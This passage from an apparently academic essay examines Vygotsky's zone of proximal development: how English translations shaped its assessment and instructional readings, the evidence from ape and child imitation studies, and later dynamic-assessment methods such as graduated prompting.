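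Meanwhile, other psychologists were using the zone to study what adults and children do together, and some connected it with scaffolding, in which a tutor temporarily takes over the harder parts of a task. Barbara Rogoff and James Wertsch collected work by several of these groups in a 1984 volume. Rogoff, Malkin and Gilbride's chapter described how adults guide babies. Peg Griffin and Cole treated the zone as belonging to a shared activity. In 1983, Cole's laboratory had written that the child and others "dynamically" achieve it between them. A chapter by Brown's group, however, presented the zone as a way to compare individual children. The volume thus gave English-speaking psychologists both readings, and contributors could cite Vygotsky for either.

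The fuller translations came too late to frame the debate. A complete *Thinking and Speech* appeared in 1987 as the first volume of the English *Collected Works*. It included the whole chapter in which Vygotsky measures zones and argues that teaching awakens maturing functions. Like the earlier version, it translated *obuchenie* as "instruction". *The Problem of Age*, his clearest statement of the assessment reading, followed only in 1998. By then a generation of psychologists and teachers had learned the concept from chapter 6. The new volumes prompted some of them to reconsider it, and Cole describes his second thoughts about *obuchenie* as part of that re-examination.

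Trainee teachers often read the chapter in a form even further from the original. One edited extract, *The interaction between learning and development*, which OER Africa offers online, shortens the chapter and adds headings. The passage about maturing processes, which began as advice to pedologists on diagnosis, appears directly under the heading "How does the ZPD help us teach?" In a margin note, the editors ask trainees whether the two children are equally "intelligent". According to the extract's introduction, the zone shows how good teaching can "accelerate and deepen learning". The editors apparently saw no difficulty in using a passage about measurement as a lesson about teaching, though chapter 6 gave them little reason to see one.

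In *Versions of Vygotsky*, Gillen (2000) questions the picture of Vygotsky as a guru for education and argues, among other things, that he probably did not think the zone important or original. The claim about originality is plausible. In Mitchell's translation Vygotsky refers to the "so-called" zone, as one might with a term already in use, and he credited Meumann in the first lecture in which he is known to have mentioned it. The claim about importance is harder to accept, because in the same passage he calls the zone a new concept "of extreme importance". Chapter 6 retains this description of the zone's importance but omits "so-called".

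### Did translation cause the split?

Cole calls readers' neglect of school instruction "at least one of the causes" of the disagreement, and he is probably right. The stronger claim that the two readings are an accident of translation is hard to support, because the Russian texts contain both. If Mitchell's translation had been published in 1978 instead, its readers would still have found zones of two years and six months in one place and the creation of the zone a few pages later.

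Psychologists who can read Vygotsky in Russian also disagree about what the zone is. Valsiner and van der Veer worked from the Russian and concluded that he used the zone mainly as a descriptive term. Cole also reads Russian, but his laboratory treated the zone as a feature of joint activity. Their disagreement suggests that English wording is not the main source of the dispute.

Vygotsky's unpublished manuscripts may yet provide new evidence. *The Essential Vygotsky* noted in 2004 that his family still held most of his papers and that scholars had yet to study them closely, and a selection of his notebooks came out in 2018. But Vygotsky published some of the disputed sentences himself, and other people printed the rest soon after his death. They will remain on the record whatever the drafts contain, and a draft could at most show which of them he meant to keep.

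The translators and editors did considerably change the emphasis. The word "potential" made the zone sound like a hidden capacity, and the word "learning" removed the teacher from the sentence about creating it. The passage from the lecture gave the assessment reading a clear, quotable definition, while the instructional reading lost the examples that explained what kind of teaching Vygotsky had in mind. An English-speaking teacher defending the instructional reading in 1980 therefore had a weaker text than a Russian colleague who owned the 1935 collection.

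## Why success with help should count as evidence about a mind

Examiners in Vygotsky's day threw out answers that children reached with help because they believed that a child could imitate anything, so a copied solution showed nothing about the child's mind. Vygotsky had to refute this view before a score reached with help could count as evidence. He did so in the discussion of imitation that the 1978 editors placed after the definition of the zone.

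He gave versions of the argument in four texts of 1933 and 1934, with much the same examples each time. Its steps are:

1. A person can imitate an intellectual act only with some understanding of it.
2. Such understanding requires psychological functions that are at least maturing.
3. So a child who fails alone and succeeds with help has maturing functions.
4. What is maturing today will support solo performance tomorrow.

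"Imitation" here has Vygotsky's broad sense. In *The Problem of Age*, he excludes automatic copying but includes answering leading questions, so a child can imitate without being shown anything to copy.

### Sums, equations and chess

In *Thinking and Speech* Vygotsky uses himself as the example. If he knows arithmetic but gets stuck on a hard sum, a demonstration lets him solve it at once. If he knows no higher mathematics, watching someone solve a differential equation does not advance his thinking at all. And if he cannot play chess, he still cannot play a match after a master shows him how.

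The chess example works because a match is unpredictable. The opponent will soon make a move that the master's demonstration did not cover, and a non-player will have no idea how to answer it. (If the master stood behind the non-player and dictated every move, the non-player might well win.)

The equation is less convincing. Someone who knows no higher mathematics could copy the solution from the blackboard line by line and hand in a correct answer. Vygotsky would not count this as imitation, because the person has understood nothing. But an examiner who sees only the answer could not tell such copying from imitation, so Vygotsky needed an independent sign of understanding, which he found in research on apes.

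### Köhler's apes

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had watched chimpanzees use sticks and other objects to get food that was out of reach. He wanted to know whether they had worked out these solutions or picked them up by watching. One ape had arrived by ship and had seen sailors scrub the deck with brooms and pull things down with poles. So Köhler tested whether apes could imitate actions too hard for them to think of on their own, and found that they could not.

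Vygotsky concluded that an ape can imitate with understanding only what it could also do alone. In his view, a demonstration does not raise its level, and in the December 1933 lecture he said that the ape has no zone of proximal development. People can train an ape to do harder things, such as riding a bicycle, but he regarded the result as a mechanical habit.

This research led him to treat the speed of learning as the sign of understanding. When an animal grasps a solution, its errors drop suddenly from 100 per cent to zero and it never has to relearn it, whereas errors decline slowly over many repetitions when it learns by drill.

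Some of Köhler's followers thought that children could not imitate beyond their mental age, which Vygotsky called absurd. One of Köhler's co-workers accepted that children could go further with help but thought they all went equally far, so that every eight-year-old could reach the level of a ten-year-old. Vygotsky replied that one eight-year-old reached the level of a ten-year-old and another only that of a nine-year-old. If the co-worker had been right, mental age would have determined a child's zone, and nobody would have needed to measure it.

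The ape research supports the first step of Vygotsky's argument more than the third. On Köhler's account, an ape that imitates successfully shows an ability it already has. If children were like apes in this respect, a test with help would reveal only mature functions that the ordinary test had missed. Vygotsky's argument requires that children can do more with help than they can alone, though only to a limited extent, and the evidence for that has to come from children.

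*Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers asked 40 four-year-olds to build something very tall. None of them thought of making a tripod, but children of that age could build one after an adult showed them how.

### What later researchers found in apes

Some primatologists still hold a view close to Vygotsky's reading of Köhler. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues argue in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (2020) that apes rarely or never copy *how* another ape does something. Seeing another ape at work may draw an ape's attention to a stone or a nut, but the ape then reinvents the technique for itself. The "zone of latent solutions", a name that echoes Vygotsky's, is the set of techniques that members of a species can invent this way.

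In one of their examples, a peanut sits at the bottom of a fixed tube, and a chimpanzee can get it by spitting water into the tube until the nut floats within reach. Some chimpanzees watched a demonstration of spitting, while others only saw someone pour water in from a bottle. Both groups then spat at about the same rate, so the chimpanzees did not need to see spitting to do it.

The best evidence against Vygotsky's claim comes from *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open and put the ball inside. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months, although about 75 balls lay around the box. The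 researchers left the boxes in place for another eight months, with less supervision, and found no sign that any chimpanzee had succeeded.

They then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Within two months, 14 more chimpanzees had learned to work the box, each after being nearby for at least nine successes. Chimpanzees who had seen more successes tended to learn sooner.

The chimpanzees seem to have succeeded with help after failing alone, which Vygotsky thought apes could not do. The first of three possible defences of his view is that they might eventually have solved the box by themselves. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* (2020) describes another experiment in which chimpanzees without a demonstrator eventually discovered all but two of the methods for getting the bait, though eleven months is a long time to wait. Watching may also have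 contributed only part of the effect, since the researchers' estimate of its share of the learning ranged from 18.5 to 100 per cent.

The third defence is that the chimpanzees may not have copied the technique. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave this open, because the chimpanzees could have learned only which objects mattered and where to use them. But this uncertainty barely helps defend Vygotsky's position, because he cared whether an animal understands a solution, not whether it reproduces the exact movements. According to *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (2025), apes that watch a tool user attend mainly to what the tool does, while people copy the technique more closely. An ape that works out what the ball and drawer are for and finds its own way of using them would be closer to Vygotsky's intellectual imitation than one that repeats the gestures.

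Other results support Vygotsky. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023) reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn toolmaking under six kinds of social learning, though four animals are too few to show much about a species. Tennie and colleagues think the evidence that ordinary apes copy techniques is weak at best, but they accept that apes raised by humans do copy. Vygotsky had cited failed attempts to teach young apes to speak as proof that instruction could not change an ape's intellect. Copying an action is a much smaller achievement than speech, but a human upbringing seems able to give apes some abilities they would otherwise lack.

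Vygotsky was probably wrong that apes have no zone. His broader claim that there are limits to what an individual can imitate is better supported. One chimpanzee in Zambia, Rachel, learned to work the box after nine observations, while another, Maggie, was close by for 289 successes and never learned. They resemble Vygotsky's two eight-year-olds, although they lived in different groups and so did not see exactly the same demonstrations.

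### Copying steps that do nothing

Children often copy steps that have no purpose, which we would not expect if people could imitate only what they understand. In a typical experiment, an adult taps the top of a box three times with a stick and then opens a door to get a toy. The tapping does nothing, but many children tap the box before they open it. Psychologists call this overimitation. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* (Marin, Richert and Fong, 2026) reports considerable evidence that it persists even when children have had a chance to explore the box.

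One reply is that these children understand the tapping as a rule. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023), a review of research on apes and children, reports that children overimitate less when the experimenter leaves the room, and may stop completely once the experimenter says the experiment is over. A child who thought tapping opened the door would have no reason to stop. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) describes how children copy either the result or the whole procedure, depending on what they think the adult is trying to do.

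This reply has merit, but it means accepting that children sometimes copy an action for social reasons without understanding how it contributes to the result. According to *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver* (2024), dogs also sometimes copy pointless actions, and do so more when the person is their own caregiver. A wish to please or belong could explain this, even if the dogs don't grasp a rule.

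Vygotsky could also reply that copying of this kind isn't imitation in his sense, because he restricted the word to acts that a person understands. But then imitation requires understanding by definition, and the examiner still has to find out whether a given child imitated or merely copied. Vygotsky's sign of understanding, a sudden and permanent drop in errors, appears only over several attempts, so an examiner who gives each problem once can't observe it.

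Marin and colleagues raise a similar problem with how researchers score overimitation. Many studies record only whether a child performed an action, so a child who taps once gets the same score as one who taps five times, and the order of the actions may not affect the score either. Such a score does not show how the child understood the task. Nor does a correct answer given with help on a mental test, unless the examiner also changes the problem to see whether the child can adapt the solution.

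### Because and although

Vygotsky next argues that help works only if the relevant functions have begun to mature. Chaiklin likewise holds that the interaction does not create these functions. Vygotsky's evidence comes from experiments in which schoolchildren had to finish sentences that broke off at "because" or "although". Some sentences were about everyday events and others about social science topics from school.

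The children completed sentences with "because" better on school topics than on everyday ones, even though they knew far more about falling off a bicycle than about the Paris Commune. They used "because" correctly in conversation, but when asked to complete a sentence they might write that a cyclist fell and broke his leg because he was taken to hospital. Vygotsky's explanation was that a teacher had already worked through the school topics with them, explaining, asking questions and correcting mistakes, and that they were still using this help when they completed the sentences in the teacher's absence. He said the same of a pupil who does homework by following a model from class.

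The children in the same grade did equally badly on both kinds of sentence when the word was "although". Vygotsky thought this was because they had not yet mastered "although" in ordinary speech, so the lessons had nothing to build on. Two years later, the same advantage for school topics appeared with "although".

His argument predicts this pattern, but memorization could also explain it. One child completed a sentence by writing that the USSR could have a planned economy because there was no private property, which a Soviet pupil could have learned by heart. Lessons may also have contained fewer sentences with "although" for younger pupils to remember. Vygotsky's account better explains why the two words followed the same course two years apart, but memory could have contributed to the high scores.

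Someone who holds the instructional reading could object that help might start a function rather than draw on one that is already maturing. A year of lessons could plausibly do that, but a ten-second leading question is much less likely to, because Vygotsky thought that functions take years to develop. If a child solves a problem moments after such a question, the child must already have had most of what they used to solve it.

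### Help that supplies the answer

A bigger problem is that some kinds of help leave the child very little to do. Vygotsky allowed help ranging from a leading question to a full demonstration, but he did not rank the different kinds.

Suppose a train travels 60 kilometres in an hour and a half, and a child has to work out how far it will go in four hours at the same speed. The examiner might ask how far the train goes in half an hour. The child still has to divide 60 by three, see that there are eight half-hours in four hours, and multiply 20 by eight. If the examiner begins the solution by writing "20 kilometres every half-hour", the child only has to do the last two steps. If the examiner works through the whole problem, gets 160 kilometres and asks the child to repeat the solution, a child with a good memory can do so without arithmetic. In the lecture, Vygotsky mentions researchers who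 asked children to repeat a complete solution.

A full demonstration does not always make the task easiest. If the examiner demonstrates one train problem and then sets another with different numbers, the child has to recognise that the same method applies. That may be harder than answering a leading question about the original problem. So to rank kinds of help, an examiner has to consider what each one leaves for the child to do.

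Vygotsky's best reply is that help improves a child's performance only up to a limit. The two eight-year-olds got the same help from the examiner but stopped at different levels. If children could copy anything, both would have solved every problem. The difference must therefore come from the children themselves.

This is a strong reply to the view that success with help reveals nothing about a child, but it does not establish what that success reveals. The child who reached the twelve-year-old level with help might have reasoned more maturely, but might also have remembered demonstrations better or felt more at ease with the examiner. Later psychologists dealt with part of this problem by giving hints in a fixed order and counting how many a child needed.

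Another difficulty is that success with help does not always show that an ability is *maturing*. Vygotsky gets stuck on the hard sum and then succeeds after a demonstration, but his ability to do arithmetic matured long ago. A child may also have a mature ability and fail to use it, perhaps because the child misread the question or gave up too soon. A hint would then produce the same change from failure to success.

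Vygotsky's sign of understanding adds to this difficulty. If a child sees a solution once and can use it alone from then on, the child's functions were apparently mature enough already. If they were still maturing, the child should need help for some time. Vygotsky could answer that a child may learn to solve one kind of problem suddenly while the function behind it develops slowly across many subjects. This answer fits his view that development is only beginning when a child has learned to add, but it makes success on one problem weak evidence about the function.

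Mental tests partly avoid the difficulty because they contain many problems. A misreading might explain one failure, but probably not why a child fails nearly everything above the eight-year-old level. After a child succeeds with help, an examiner could also give a new problem of the same kind without help. A child who only needed a reminder should now succeed alone, while a child whose functions are still maturing should often need help again. The test Vygotsky describes with the two eight-year-olds does not include this check.

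### From today to tomorrow

The last step predicts future development from a finding about the present. Vygotsky limited this prediction to cases where the conditions of development stay the same. He cited McCarthy's study in support, but it is weak evidence. Older children would be able to do alone what younger ones did with guidance if most children received some teaching in between. The study also concerns what is typical at each age, so it does not show that a child who does unusually well with help at four will be ahead at six.

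In a more useful comparison from the lecture, Vygotsky divided schoolchildren by IQ and by the size of their zones, counting a zone of more than three years as large and one of less than two years as small. He reports that children with similar zones progressed more alike than children with similar IQs. A low-IQ child with a large zone progressed more like a high-IQ child with a large zone than like a low-IQ child with a small one. If this is right, performance with help predicts something about children's progress that solo performance misses. Vygotsky says the study was massive, but he gives no figures for the size of the difference.

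He then describes a second comparison, between children whose classes matched their own ability to read and children who were readers among non-readers or non-readers among readers. Whether a child suited the class mattered more than IQ, and this result was even clearer than the one for the zone. So a child with a large zone may do badly in the wrong class, and an examiner who wants to forecast the child's progress needs to know what the school will teach.

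The forecast is most defensible as a comparison between children who will receive similar, suitable teaching. The examiner can then say which child should progress faster, but not when either will solve the harder problems alone.

The meaning of "alone" is also unclear. If a pupil who follows a classroom model at home is still working with the teacher, as Vygotsky thought, then a pupil who passes a solo test next year may also be relying on help from this year. To find out whether the function has matured, the examiner would have to set a problem that the pupil's lessons did not cover.

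## The zone as a measured gap between solo and assisted performance

Vygotsky's main evidence that a measured zone can predict a child's progress comes from his December 1933 lecture, where he reported that schoolchildren with zones of similar size progressed more alike than those with similar IQs. He left out most of the details needed to check this, and the psychologists who later measured assisted performance had to decide for themselves what to count.

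### Vygotsky's study of IQ and zone size

Vygotsky divided children starting school into a high group (IQs above 110), a middle group (90 to 110) and a low group (70 to 90). Lewis Terman in the United States, Cyril Burt in England and Pavel Blonsky in Moscow had found that high IQs tended to fall during the school years, low ones to rise and middle ones to stay much the same. Yet the children who started with high IQs still did best in class, and the study grew out of this puzzle.

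Vygotsky approached the puzzle by separating absolute achievement, which is how well a child meets the demands of the class, from relative achievement, which is how much the child has gained since starting. An adult who joined a second-grade class would come top in absolute achievement and bottom in relative achievement. He ranked the three groups of children as follows:

| IQ at entry | Change in IQ | Absolute achievement | Relative achievement |
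|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Middle | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Low | 1st | 3rd | 1st |

Vygotsky found that the size of a child's zone mattered more than IQ only for changes in IQ and relative achievement. IQ still predicted absolute achievement. Poehner (2008) therefore overstates the finding in *The Origins of Dynamic Assessment* by saying that zone size predicted school performance better than IQ did.

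Vygotsky remarks that he could have picked 40, 400 or 4,000 children to illustrate the result, but never says how many took part. He also doesn't explain how he judged that two children had progressed alike or give their scores, so a reader cannot tell whether the low-IQ children with large zones gained two IQ points or twenty. He left out children with zones between two and three years, and comparing extremes tends to make a difference look bigger than it is across a whole school. Poehner adds that nobody can now know what help the children received.

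Relative achievement is a slippery measure too. In Vygotsky's example, one group of children goes from reading 20 words a minute to 30, and another goes from five to 15. Both gain ten words, but he counts this as a 1.5-fold improvement for the faster readers and a threefold improvement for the slower ones. On this measure, children who start low have a large advantage. (It doesn't explain why the middle group came last, but Vygotsky set that group aside as the least investigated.)

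### Could chance explain the falling IQs?

Chance probably explains a good part of the fall. An IQ score depends partly on luck, such as how well a child slept or which questions came up. A group of high scorers will contain more children who had good luck than bad, and on a second test their luck will be ordinary on average. Their scores will then drop even if the children have not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the average and the spread of scores stay the same, its size is given by

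expected later score = 100 + *r* × (first score − 100)

where *r* is the correlation between the two tests. If *r* is 0.8, children who first scored 120 will average 116 later, those who scored 80 will average 84, and those who scored 100 will stay where they were. This is the pattern that puzzled Vygotsky, in all three groups. Over several years children also develop at different rates, which lowers *r* and makes the effect larger.

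Vygotsky instead thought that most high scorers were no more gifted than other children but came from homes with books, and that school then evened out the conditions. He put the share of such children at more than 70 per cent, then gave 57 per cent from his own data in two schools, without explaining the difference. He may have been partly right, but he doesn't report the spread of scores across all the children, which would help test his explanation. If school was levelling the children, that spread should have narrowed over the four years of primary school. Regression to the mean leaves the spread as it was, because some children from the middle move out to the extremes.

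He knew that averages can mislead, though he doesn't seem to have considered this particular way it can happen. In his example, most people with a cough in autumn have flu and recover at home within a week, but a doctor who took this for a law would be badly wrong on a tuberculosis ward.

Chance could also have produced some of the result about zones. Suppose two children can both normally reach the eight-year-old level alone and the ten-year-old level with help. On the day of the test, one is tired and scores seven alone, while the other guesses well and scores nine. With help both reach ten, so their zones come out as three years and one year. A year later both have improved by a year and score nine alone. The child with the three-year zone appears to have gained two years, and the child with the one-year zone appears to have gained nothing.

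Comparing children with the same IQ, as Vygotsky did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Among children with the same solo score, those who do well with help are more likely to have underperformed alone, and a second test of any kind would help identify them. To show that the help matters, a researcher would have to give some children a second solo test instead of an assisted one and find that it predicts progress less well.

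The test may also have had too few hard problems. Poehner observes that when the problems and the help are both fixed, help can eventually make no difference because the child already solves everything alone. If the hardest problems are for twelve-year-olds, a child who reaches the eleven-year-old level alone can't have a measured zone of more than one year. Vygotsky said that children from homes with books had used up much of their zone before school, but some of them may instead have been near the top of the test.

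### McCarthy's study

Vygotsky predicted that children will do alone tomorrow what they do today with help. He relied on McCarthy's 1930 study of children who could show some functions only under guidance. The reference list in the English translation of the lecture identifies the study as *The Language Development of the Preschool Child*, but Vygotsky mentions neither language nor any particular task.

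Speech is a poor basis for a general forecast. Almost every child who hears people talk learns to talk, so nearly all children who need an adult's help to express something at four can do it alone by seven. It is much less certain that a child who solves arithmetic problems with help will soon solve them alone, and this depends more on what the school teaches. A book about American preschool children is an unlikely source for what seven-year-olds can do, so it is hard to say where Vygotsky got the age-seven half of his comparison.

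### From years to hints

In a 1961 talk to American clinicians, Luria added a final solo test, which Vygotsky's example of the two eight-year-olds lacks. In Poehner's account, Luria described three children who each had an IQ of 70. He wanted an examiner to test such children alone, help them, and then test them alone again. Some children improve with help and keep the improvement, while others lose it or never improve.

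In the 1960s, the American psychologist Milton Budoff, who credited Luria, used a similar sequence with children from poor families. He thought ordinary tests underestimated their abilities. Poehner, Davin and Lantolf note in *Dynamic Assessment* that this design is nicknamed the "sandwich" because the teaching comes between two tests. In the "cake" design, the examiner offers help after each problem the child gets wrong.

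The best-known cake is the work of Ann Brown, Joseph Campione, Roberta Ferrara and their colleagues in the 1980s. *Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment*, another chapter of Poehner's book, sets out their method, which they called graduated prompting:

1. The examiner gives the child a problem. If the child is stuck, the examiner reads out the first hint from a fixed list.
2. The hints run from vague to explicit, and the last one gives the answer. The examiner goes down the list only as far as the child needs.
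3. This continues with further problems until the child meets a set criterion, such as solving problems of this type without help.
4. The score is the number of hints the child needed to get there. A low score is good.
5. The examiner then gives transfer problems. "Near" ones combine the principles the child has learned in new ways, "far" ones need an additional related rule, and "very far" ones are more complex still. The hints remain available, and the examiner counts them again.

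Each child therefore gets two results, one for how quickly they learn and one for how far they can apply what they have learned.

The group counted hints because of how it viewed intelligence. Resing (2013), in *Dynamic Testing and Individualized Instruction*, quotes a 1982 definition by Campione, Brown and Ferrara, who describe intelligence as efficiency in new learning, including the ability to profit from *incomplete* instruction. A child who solves a problem after a vague hint has supplied more of the solution than one who needs a full explanation.

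Brown's group reversed Vygotsky's measurement. Vygotsky's examiner offered help and found out how difficult a problem the child could solve with it, while Brown's group chose the problems and found out how much help the child needed. Vygotsky's zone is measured in years, so it can be compared with mental age. A hint count can't be converted into years, but Brown's method makes it much clearer what the examiner did.

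### Ferrara's study of addition

In a doctoral dissertation under Brown, *Learning Mathematics in the Zone of Proximal Development*, Ferrara (1987) used the method with American kindergarten children, who are usually five or six. The problems were single-digit additions told as little stories, with toys as props.

Ferrara first tested the children, without help, on the addition problems, IQ and knowledge of counting, such as knowing the number words in order and how to match them to objects. Each child then learned to solve some of the addition problems by counting tokens, with hints as needed. Next, the children worked on transfer problems, which differed systematically from the learned ones, again with hints. Finally, Ferrara repeated the opening tests to see how much the children had improved at solving the addition problems alone.

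Some children gained much more than others, even allowing for where they had started. IQ and counting knowledge accounted for up to 37 per cent of this variation, and the number of hints children needed on the transfer problems accounted for a further 32 per cent. So of two children with the same IQ and counting knowledge, the one who needed fewer hints on the transfer problems was likely to gain more. Ferrara concluded that much depends on how flexibly children can use what they already know.

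This evidence is far better than Vygotsky's. The hints were standardized, the results are numerical, and Ferrara allowed for starting scores, so children who began low had no built-in advantage. Luck still played some part, since a child who had a bad first day could seem to gain more than others with the same starting score.

The result still doesn't show that the forecast worked because of the hints. The children had already had some teaching before they reached the transfer problems, and those who had learned most from it would both need fewer hints and do better in the final test. A solo test at the same point might have predicted their gains nearly as well. The forecast was also modest, because it concerned the addition problems that the study had begun to teach, whereas Vygotsky wanted to know which functions would mature over the following years.

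Later studies added control groups. Resing describes one in which 77 children aged seven to nine had to continue series of figures. One group had two training sessions with graduated hints between the first and last tests, while the other took the tests without training. The trained children did significantly better on the last test and relied less on trial and error, so practice at taking the test can't be the whole explanation. The help had also changed what the children could do, which is a problem for treating hints purely as a way to measure ability. An assessor can accept this if the measurement is based on how the children responded to the first few hints, before the training had much effect.

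### What a hint score measures

A hint score is a relation between four things: a child, a task, an ordered set of hints and a criterion for success. In symbols,

*H*(child, task, hints, criterion) = the number of hints from that set that the child needs to meet that criterion on that task.

Changing any of the four can change the measured gap. Changing only the hints can even reverse the ranking of two children.

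Two hypothetical children, Ana and Ben, both fail a story problem about adding six marbles and five. Ana misheard the story and will solve the problem as soon as someone rereads it. Ben understood the story but can't add the numbers in his head and needs counters. One examiner plans to reread the story first, then ask whether the answer will be more than six, then bring out the counters. Another examiner uses the same three hints in reverse order.

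| | Story first | Counters first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 hint | 3 hints |
| Ben | 3 hints | 1 hint |

Ana looks like the quicker learner with the first list of hints, but Ben does with the second. If the same thing happens on ten problems, the scores are 10 and 30, which looks like an impressive gap whichever child is ahead. The rule that hints should go from vague to explicit doesn't settle which list to use, because it isn't obvious whether rereading a story or offering counters is the vaguer hint.

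The criterion can have the same effect. Suppose that on another task Ana needs one hint on each of the first four problems and none after that, while Ben needs three hints on the first problem and none on the rest. If the criterion is one correct answer, Ana scores 1 and Ben scores 3, because Ana makes quicker use of a hint. If it is two correct answers in a row without help, Ana scores 4 and Ben still scores 3, because he remembers the hints better.

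None of this makes the scores arbitrary. Once an examiner has fixed the task, the hints and the criterion, Ana's need for one hint is a fact about her, and another examiner with the same materials should find much the same. That is enough for the assessment reading, in which the result is a fact about the child *given that help*. But an examiner can't conclude that Ana has a wider zone than Ben regardless of the help given. Vygotsky's measurements in years have the same limitation, and he notes in the lecture that different researchers demonstrated solutions in different ways.

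The format of a test also affects the measured gap. Poehner and colleagues describe computerised tests of Chinese, French and Russian that give each learner an "actual" score for first answers and a "mediated" score that takes account of how many prompts the learner needed. Learners with the same actual score can have different mediated scores, as Vygotsky would have expected. Each multiple-choice question has five options and up to four prompts. A learner who ignored the prompts and guessed, without repeating a wrong answer, would have a 40 per cent chance of being right within two attempts. Some of the apparent response to help must therefore come from having fewer options left.

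### Minick's objection

In 1987 Norris Minick argued that psychologists who turned the zone into a score had lost Vygotsky's purpose for it, which was to explain a child's difficulties in terms of the functions that were maturing. In Poehner's summary, the argument starts from Vygotsky's comparison of an IQ score to a diagnosis of "cough", which names a symptom without explaining it. On this argument, reporting that a child "needed seven hints" explains no more than reporting that the child "has an IQ of 85". Minick concluded that examiners should instead study the qualities of the interaction between adult and child.

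Minick and others preferred the approach of the Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein, whose examiners have no script. They talk with the child, try one kind of help after another, and follow up whatever seems promising.

Resing gives the standard reply that if every child gets different help, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the children or from the examiners. Without a protocol, it is also doubtful that the same child would get the same result twice, and it is hard to give parents or teachers clear information about the child's potential.

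Both sides have a case, but they are partly arguing about different things. Minick objects to reducing a session to one number, and the reply defends giving every child the same help. An examiner can use a fixed list of hints and still write down which hint worked. In the marble problem, "Ana needed the story again, Ben needed counters" is more useful to a teacher than the numbers 1 and 3, and it stays true when the order of the hints changes. Resing's own studies record this kind of detail. In one study of 109 children in the Netherlands, with an average age of seven and a half, those from ethnic minorities needed more prompts than the others at first but progressively fewer as the training went on, a pattern that a total for the whole session would have hidden.

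Such a record still falls short of what Minick wanted. Ben's success with counters suggests that he can't yet add in his head, but the reason might be a weak memory, poor knowledge of numbers or lack of practice. To identify the function from the hint, an examiner needs a theory of which functions each hint replaces, and Vygotsky never supplied one. Valsiner and van der Veer point out that he did not describe in detail the psychological processes that he thought made up development. Feuerstein's examiners also lack such a theory, but they can rule out more explanations because they are free to try different kinds of help.

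Chaiklin's objection goes further than Minick's. As Poehner reports it, he holds that Vygotsky's zone concerns only the functions a child needs in order to move from one age period to the next, so learning to add or to speak French has no zone of its own. He would call help with such subjects "scaffolding" or "assisted instruction". Poehner replies that Vygotsky studied children in order to understand the human mind in general, and that his successors may reasonably extend his concepts. This reply justifies the research but doesn't justify using Vygotsky's term for what it measures. A hint count for addition may be a good measure of how readily a child learns addition without measuring what Vygotsky called the zone.

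### From the score to the child's future

In *Dynamic assessment*, Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018) review what decades of this work have done for schools. They distinguish dynamic *testing*, in which psychologists give children help in order to study how they reason, from dynamic *assessment*, which is meant to guide the teaching that follows. They find dynamic testing highly informative for researchers but, despite having spent years on such tests themselves, say it has yet to offer much guidance on how to teach a particular child.

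Forecasting from a dynamic test is difficult because a child's progress also depends on the help they get afterwards. In the review's hypothetical example, Olivia is struggling at school but responds well to help in a dynamic test, which suggests she could do much better. If her school carries on as before, she probably won't, and the forecast will look wrong. Valsiner and van der Veer quote the Yugoslav psychologist Ignjatović-Savić, who made the related point that a skilled examiner may get results from a child that the adults in the child's life never will, while a poor one may miss what the child could do. Ignjatović-Savić wanted to observe children with a representative sample of the people they normally learn from. That would probably give a better forecast of what will happen to a child, but a worse idea of what good teaching could achieve.

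The search for underlying functions has not succeeded so far either. If examiners could identify a weak function and strengthen it, the child's schoolwork ought to improve. Elliott and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Kearns and Fuchs of 50 studies in which struggling pupils received training in cognitive skills, sometimes alongside ordinary teaching. Few of the studies found that the training worked, and even fewer did when it came without academic teaching. Training improved some mental processes in the laboratory, at least for a while, but the gains tended not to carry over to the classroom. The fault may lie with the training rather than with the tests that identified the weakness, but the result still leaves Minick's alternative to a single number resting mainly on case studies.

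Many test designers have moved from puzzles like those in IQ tests to tasks in reading, mathematics and language. Elliott and colleagues expect these newer tests to predict performance mainly in the subject tested. If so, a child's response to hints in arithmetic may be of little use in predicting how the same child will respond to hints in reading. Vygotsky expected the opposite because he thought school subjects draw on the same maturing functions.

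## The zone as something that teaching creates

A test with graded hints measures how much help a child needs on a given day, but not how the child reached that level. On the instructional reading, the child's mental functions formed through working with someone on things the child could not yet do. This causal claim has a strong and a weak version.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

Vygotsky made both a strong and a weak claim about teaching, sometimes side by side. The strong claim is that without teaching the function would never form. The weak claim is that the function would develop anyway, and that teaching speeds it up or steers it into a different form. In the essay that contains his remark about processes that would not arise without teaching, he also writes that well-organised teaching will "facilitate" mental development and that teaching "awakens" inner processes, which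 implies that they already exist. In *Thinking and Speech* he writes that the development of the functions needed for writing "has not yet begun" when lessons start, and in the next sentence that these functions "have just entered the first phases" of it.

In *The development of academic concepts in school aged children*, Vygotsky took a position somewhere in between, arguing that teaching can raise concepts a child already has to a higher level. A reader could then accept the weak claim about the concept and the strong claim about its higher form. For example, every child learns what a brother is, but perhaps only a child who has been to school learns to define the word.

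To separate the claims, researchers would need to compare children who get the relevant teaching with similar children who do not, and then wait:

| | Soon after the lessons | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | taught children are ahead | untaught children still lack the function |
| Weak claim (speed) | taught children are ahead | untaught children have caught up |
| Weak claim (direction) | the groups solve problems differently | the groups still differ |
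| Teaching has no effect | no difference | no difference |

Most studies go no further than the middle column, where the strong claim and the claim about speed lead to the same prediction. Many also cannot easily separate the effect of lessons from the effect of age, because a child who has had a year of lessons is also a year older.

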